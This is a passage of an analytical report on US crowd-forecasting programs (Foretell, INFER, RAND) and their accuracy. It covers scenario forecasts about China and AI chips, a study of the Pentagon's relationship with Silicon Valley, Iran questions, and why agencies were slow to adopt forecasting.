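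The world of 2025 looked most like Tense Economic-Security Balance. Tensions between the US and China were high, which rules out Virtually Integrated. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that in October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips. The AI industry was also booming, which rules out Domestic & Securitized. Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025) put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI alone at more than $13 billion.

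One of the crowd's two favored scenarios was therefore about right. But there were only three scenarios, so two picked at random would have included the right one two-thirds of the time. The forecasts also covered events only into 2021, before the export controls and ChatGPT. Aiken and Page had attributed the boom to public interest in health screening, driverless cars and factory robots after the pandemic, but language models drove much of the real one. None of their scenarios described a strong Chinese AI industry, but by January 2025 a Chinese model ranked third on Chatbot Arena.

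The method was weakest in how it linked metrics to scenarios. CSET had paired a surge in remote software jobs with friendlier relations with China. The crowd correctly expected the surge, as the 16-metric test later confirmed, but the friendlier relations never came. Forecasters can therefore get a metric right and still point policymakers to the wrong scenario.

### Experts and the crowd on Chinese lithography

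RAND's last known study of the crowd's accuracy was about lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. US export controls target these machines because China needs them to make advanced chips. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, wanted to know whether China could build its own. In a 2024 interview with the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Dang listed possible routes, including domestic research, joint ventures with foreign companies, recruiting foreign engineers, reverse-engineering and theft.

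The crowd forecast whether, before 1 January 2026, a Chinese organization would produce deep ultraviolet immersion machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. It also forecast whether, before 1 January 2030, one would produce or sell extreme ultraviolet machines, which print finer patterns, that could process at least 90 wafers an hour. These thresholds excluded prototypes too slow for mass production. Forecasting ended on 30 November 2024, 13 months before the first deadline, so the crowd could not use later news to improve its forecasts.

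For comparison, RAND used the Delphi method. It developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). In a Delphi study, selected experts give estimates and reasons over several rounds and can revise them in response to feedback from the group. *Modernizing Defense Through Crowdsourcing* notes that the method usually involves a narrower group than crowd forecasting and puts less weight on scoring and rewarding individual accuracy.

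RAND published the comparison in May 2026 as *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a site that catalogs think-tank research, the two groups identified similar influences on China's progress, and the Delphi panel was slightly more accurate. The panel had stressed how little time China had, which suggests that it gave the lower probability and that no qualifying machine appeared by the first deadline. The summary doesn't give the panel's size or either group's probabilities.

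Only the first question could have been scored by then, so the finding is very weak evidence about the two methods. If the panel had given the event a 5 percent chance and the crowd had given it 10 percent, their Brier scores would have been 0.005 and 0.02 when it did not happen. On a single question about an event that does not happen, the group that gives the lower probability gets the better Brier score, even if its estimate was too low.

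The panel also had both more expertise than the crowd and a different procedure, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A fairer test would have experts use both methods, or have some of the crowd do a Delphi exercise. Motivation may have differed too, because RAND had announced that the crowd's forecasts would not be scored, so participants could not improve their leaderboard positions by working harder on them. The question on extreme ultraviolet machines would add a second result, but neither group's forecast can be scored until 2030 unless China produces a qualifying machine sooner.

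## Did the forecasts reach policymakers, and what did the program learn?

Officials commissioned some of the program's questions, and the staff sent them reports on the answers. But neither INFER's review of 2023 nor RAND's of 2024 describes a decision that changed because of a forecast.

The staff knew early on that reaching policymakers would be difficult. Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, gave two reasons why crowd forecasting had not become a regular part of policymaking. Policymakers' questions are usually too big to forecast directly, and a probability by itself lacks context. An official who reads that the risk of a South China Sea conflict over the coming half-year is 7 percent can't tell whether to worry more or less than before.

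### Using the crowd to settle an argument

Page tried a remedy on one big question, the future of the Defense Department's relationship with Silicon Valley. The department wanted Silicon Valley's technology and talent, but Google employees had protested in 2018 against their company's work for the department, and experts disagreed about how serious the rift was. CSET recruited 17 stakeholders, including current or former defense officials and people from Google, Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic.

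The staff used interviews to identify six factors that might affect the relationship, such as Chinese military aggression and protests in Silicon Valley. They added two measures of the relationship itself, contracts and the department's access to technical talent, and chose 19 metrics to represent all eight. The stakeholders forecast these metrics in a survey, and 382 people on Foretell made more than 2,700 forecasts on them.

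The survey also asked whether the relationship would improve over five years, and whether an increase in each factor would help or hurt it. This let Page separate disagreement about a factor's effect from disagreement about how the factor would change. For example, 82 percent of the stakeholders thought more Chinese aggression would improve the relationship, but they could still disagree about how aggressive China would be. The crowd could help with the second kind of disagreement by acting as a neutral third party.

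Ten stakeholders expected the relationship to improve, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse. Page compared the ten optimists with the other seven, who can be called pessimists for short. The two groups' forecasts differed significantly on three metrics, and the crowd was closer to the pessimists on all three. Two of the three can now be checked against public figures:

| Metric | Optimists | Pessimists | Crowd | Outcome |
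|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% | At most 39% |
| Yearly revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Yearly value of those companies' Defense Department contracts, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.3–1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | Not known |

The first outcome comes from Gallup's June 2024 poll, in which 61 percent of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the military. The metric counted people who answered "some" or "very little," so it was at most 39 percent and probably only a point or two lower. The revenue outcome is the sum of the revenue in the companies' quarterly filings for the 12 months to June 2024.

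Both times, the crowd sided with the group whose forecast was closer to the outcome, but everyone's error was larger than the gap between the two groups. On revenue, the optimists and pessimists were $0.3 trillion apart, while the crowd's forecast was about $0.6 trillion too high. An official who used the crowd's forecast to settle the disagreement would still have expected a third more revenue than the companies earned.

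The survey's design may explain part of the stakeholders' error. For metrics like revenue, they chose one of five bands around a projection of past data instead of giving their own numbers, and CSET converted each choice into the middle of its band. Technology revenue was growing unusually fast in 2021, so a forecast tied to the trend was likely to be too high. But the crowd, which could enter any figure, made much the same mistake.

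The outcomes of two forecasts on unlikely events were known sooner, and the results were mixed. The crowd gave an 8 percent chance that China would seize a Taiwanese-held feature in the South China Sea within six months, while the optimists gave 13 percent and the pessimists 21 percent. China did not seize one, so the crowd was closest. The crowd also gave a 17 percent chance that the United States would acknowledge within a year that an autonomous drone had identified and attacked a person. No such acknowledgment is known, so the optimists' 7 percent looks better.

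The three significant differences are also weaker evidence than they seem. Page mentioned no correction for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 19 comparisons would produce about one false positive on average. If the metrics were independent, three or more false positives would occur about 7 percent of the time.

The strongest result is for contracts, which had a correlation of 0.7 with stakeholders' overall expectations. With 17 people, chance would produce a correlation that strong only about twice in 1,000 tries, so it would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. But contracts were one of CSET's two measures of the relationship, so it's not surprising that people who expected more contracts also expected the relationship to improve.

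The other two correlations were about 0.5 in size and would not remain statistically significant after such a correction. It was also unclear what the revenue forecast implied for the relationship, because 24 percent of the stakeholders thought a stronger technology sector would improve it and 29 percent thought the opposite. Only confidence in the military remains, and the two groups were three percentage points apart on it.

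Page suggested that stakeholders whose forecasts were outliers should adjust them and then reconsider their view of the relationship. The study doesn't report a second survey, so we can't know whether any did. Page also acknowledged that some things stakeholders considered critical, such as the department's culture, were hard to measure. As a next step, the study proposed conditional forecasts, in which the crowd would estimate what would happen with and without a given policy.

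### Issue decomposition

INFER developed the same approach into issue decomposition and involved government experts. For each issue, it identified the drivers that would influence the outcome, then looked for signals forecasters could predict that would show movement in each driver.

Iran's nuclear program was one of the main examples. INFER worked on it with Beth Sanner, an adviser to the program and a former deputy director of national intelligence. The overall question was whether Iran would produce a nuclear weapon, and each of the three drivers had its own forecast questions:

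- **External threats:** Would anyone attack an Iranian nuclear or missile facility in the next six months?
- **Internal preferences:** Would Ali Khamenei flee the country or cease to be Supreme Leader before March 2024?
- **International incentives:** Would Iran announce before 2025 that it was leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement?

Another question in this set was whether international inspectors would report uranium enriched to at least 90 percent. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive, the crowd's final forecast was 0 percent, and the inspectors made no such report.

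INFER (2023) used the method again for a government stakeholder who wanted to know how armed groups such as Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis could advance Iran's agenda. In a workshop, US intelligence and defense experts helped break the question into Iran's desire to influence the groups, its ability to do so, and the groups' own aims and strength. In the three scenarios, the groups did less for Iran, about the same, or more.

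This example shows how hard it is to combine individual forecasts into a conclusion about a larger issue. INFER wrote that stronger outside opposition could make Iran rely more on armed groups. But in INFER's scenario of declining influence, sanctions and military pressure left Iran less able to fund and arm them. A rising forecast of military pressure could therefore support either conclusion. INFER later added a heatmap to its reports to show the direction of each forecast's effect on the larger issue. Somebody has to decide those directions, because the crowd's probabilities don't provide them.

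INFER also decomposed possible disruptions to semiconductor supply chains and gave analysts reports for monitoring the warning signs. Its review of 2023 covers this work in one sentence, which does not identify the analysts or describe what they did with the reports.

### What officials did with the forecasts

After the move to RAND, the program worked largely through RAND's own researchers. The RAND Forecasting Initiative described five projects at the end of 2024:

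| Project | Immediate user | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Russian disinformation and Germany's 2025 elections | RAND researchers | Develop countermeasures |
| Chinese lithography | RAND researchers | Inform proposals for US policy on AI |
| Security in Africa | RAND researchers | Inform published commentaries |
| Security hotspots around the world | Unnamed US government stakeholder | Raise awareness of unlikely but serious events |
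| Pandemics caused by bioengineering | RAND researchers | Explore long-term risks, with questions to open in 2025 |

Four of the five forecasts could reach an official only through a RAND study. The study could supply context that a bare probability lacks, but it also makes the crowd's influence harder to trace. If an official acts on a RAND report, the forecast may have been central to its argument or may only have confirmed what the researchers already thought.

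The project on hotspots also asked the crowd to forecast rare events, which is difficult. Chris Adams, one of the program's forecasters, argued in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* that quantitative questions with midrange answers were more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events. Officials often most want to know about rare events, but a program needs many such forecasts before it can tell a 1 percent risk from a 5 percent one.

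There is good evidence that officials commissioned questions. INFER's work on armed groups and RAND's on hotspots both began with a government stakeholder, though the program named neither stakeholder. Officials also spent time helping to design questions, which suggests real interest.

The evidence that officials received forecasts comes from the program itself. INFER wrote that it periodically sent "snapshot reports" to government stakeholders, and it archived them on its site. These accounts don't include a recipient's description of reading or using a report.

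The program's reviews describe plans to use forecasts but identify no decision that changed because of one. In its "impact overview" for 2024, RAND wrote that forecasts "will help inform" policy proposals and that researchers "plan to use" them. Some uses may have been classified, and a forecast can also be useful by confirming a decision. Still, an impact overview would have been a natural place for an example, even an anonymous one.

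The staff could have collected better evidence. Page's survey recorded what stakeholders believed before they saw the crowd's answer. Asking officials the same questions before and after each report would at least have let the staff measure whether the forecasts changed anyone's expectations.

### Why agencies were slow to adopt crowd forecasting

Earlier government programs had the same problem. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, examined the intelligence agencies' classified prediction market, which started in 2010. It drew about 190,000 forecasts, nearly as many as Foretell and its successors would collect, and they were more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. But one interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. The National Intelligence Council,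 which produces assessments for the intelligence agencies as a group, took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA saw running a mature system as outside its research mission, and the funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues sorted the obstacles named in 25 interviews with national security professionals into five categories:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
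| Bureaucratic politics, including analysts' lack of incentives | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Little awareness of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

The exact percentages deserve little weight because the researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and counted an answer toward a category if any one researcher thought it fit. But the gap between the top three obstacles and the other two is large. One interviewee complained that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful." Another, a former analyst who had worked with the raw material of intelligence reports, had thought the platforms were for bored colleagues without a real job.

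Many interviewees wanted a senior "champion" who would ask for the forecasts and, ideally, control a budget. One thought a few stories about forecasts that had affected important decisions would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy. The program published neither such stories nor a full accuracy report.

*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) gives a similar account, but it is probably not independent evidence. It also relies on 25 interviews, shares an author, and includes the same quotation from someone who wanted to know "how the platform worked". Open Philanthropy, INFER's funder, supported this paper too. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen blamed the failure of earlier programs partly on their lack of a clear end user and partly on the gap between a research project and a permanent government service.

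In the interviews, most officials preferred percentages to phrases such as "moderately likely," which interviewees took to mean anything from 50 to 75 percent. Officials also wanted to know who had made a forecast and why, and wanted analysts who disagreed with the crowd to explain their reasons. Several suggested putting forecasts in documents officials already read, such as the president's daily intelligence briefing.

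INFER met some of these wishes. Its clients helped choose the questions, and its reports included the forecasters' reasoning, which it began to summarize with AI in 2023. It had more trouble finding a permanent place in government. Ciocca and colleagues expected two more INFER platforms in 2022, for civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. INFER's review of 2023 mentions neither, although the program might not have publicized a classified site.

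On average, the interviewees gave a 74 percent chance that the US government would adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years. That period runs to about 2032, so the closure of RAND's public site doesn't prove them wrong.

*Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024), also blamed internal politics. They argued that the earlier tournaments had favored questions that were easy to write and resolve over those that mattered for policy. They recommended having decision-makers help write the questions, including forecasts in regular briefings, and reviewing how the forecasts affected decisions. They also named the RAND Forecasting Initiative as a possible home for a new government program. INFER had been involving officials in its questions for at least a year by then, so the larger gaps were in briefings and reviews.

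The forecasters' incentives caused some of the difficulty. A leaderboard that counts all questions equally rewards people for making quick forecasts on many topics, even if one question matters far more to a policymaker. It also discourages forecasters from sharing their best arguments, since rivals can copy them. The program countered this by paying its Pros to work on assigned topics, but most participants still chose their own.

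### Fitting forecasts into analysts' work

RAND's papers from 2026 treat forecasting as an addition to methods that analysts already use. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) proposed combining it with scenario planning and red teaming, in which analysts argue from an opponent's point of view. This answers a concern, which Samotin and colleagues drew from earlier research on bureaucratic politics, that analysts who built their careers on subject expertise may resist crowd forecasts as a threat to their influence.

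A second paper, by Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus, describes a method called integrated strategic forecasting. A team agrees with policymakers on the issue and writes several scenarios. It breaks these down into drivers and signals and turns the signals into forecast questions, much as CSET and INFER had done. The team then feeds the forecasts back into the scenarios, reconsiders its assumptions when a result is surprising, and briefs policymakers in time for their regular planning.

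The paper also recommends choosing questions by their value of information, meaning how much the answer would help with the larger issue. Suppose a scenario has a 40 percent chance, and a team is considering two questions about events that each have a 25 percent chance:

| | Scenario's chance if the event happens | Scenario's chance if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 70% | 30% | 15 points |
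| Question B | 43% | 39% | 1.5 points |

For question A, the average change is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15 points. By this simple measure, it is worth ten times as much as question B, although both are equally easy to post and score. A question about remote software jobs, which CSET had wrongly linked to friendlier relations with China, would have been a poor choice by the same measure.

The calculation requires the two conditional probabilities for each question, which an ordinary forecast of the event does not provide. A team can get them from experts, whose disagreements were the reason for consulting a crowd, or ask the crowd for conditional forecasts, as Page proposed in 2021.
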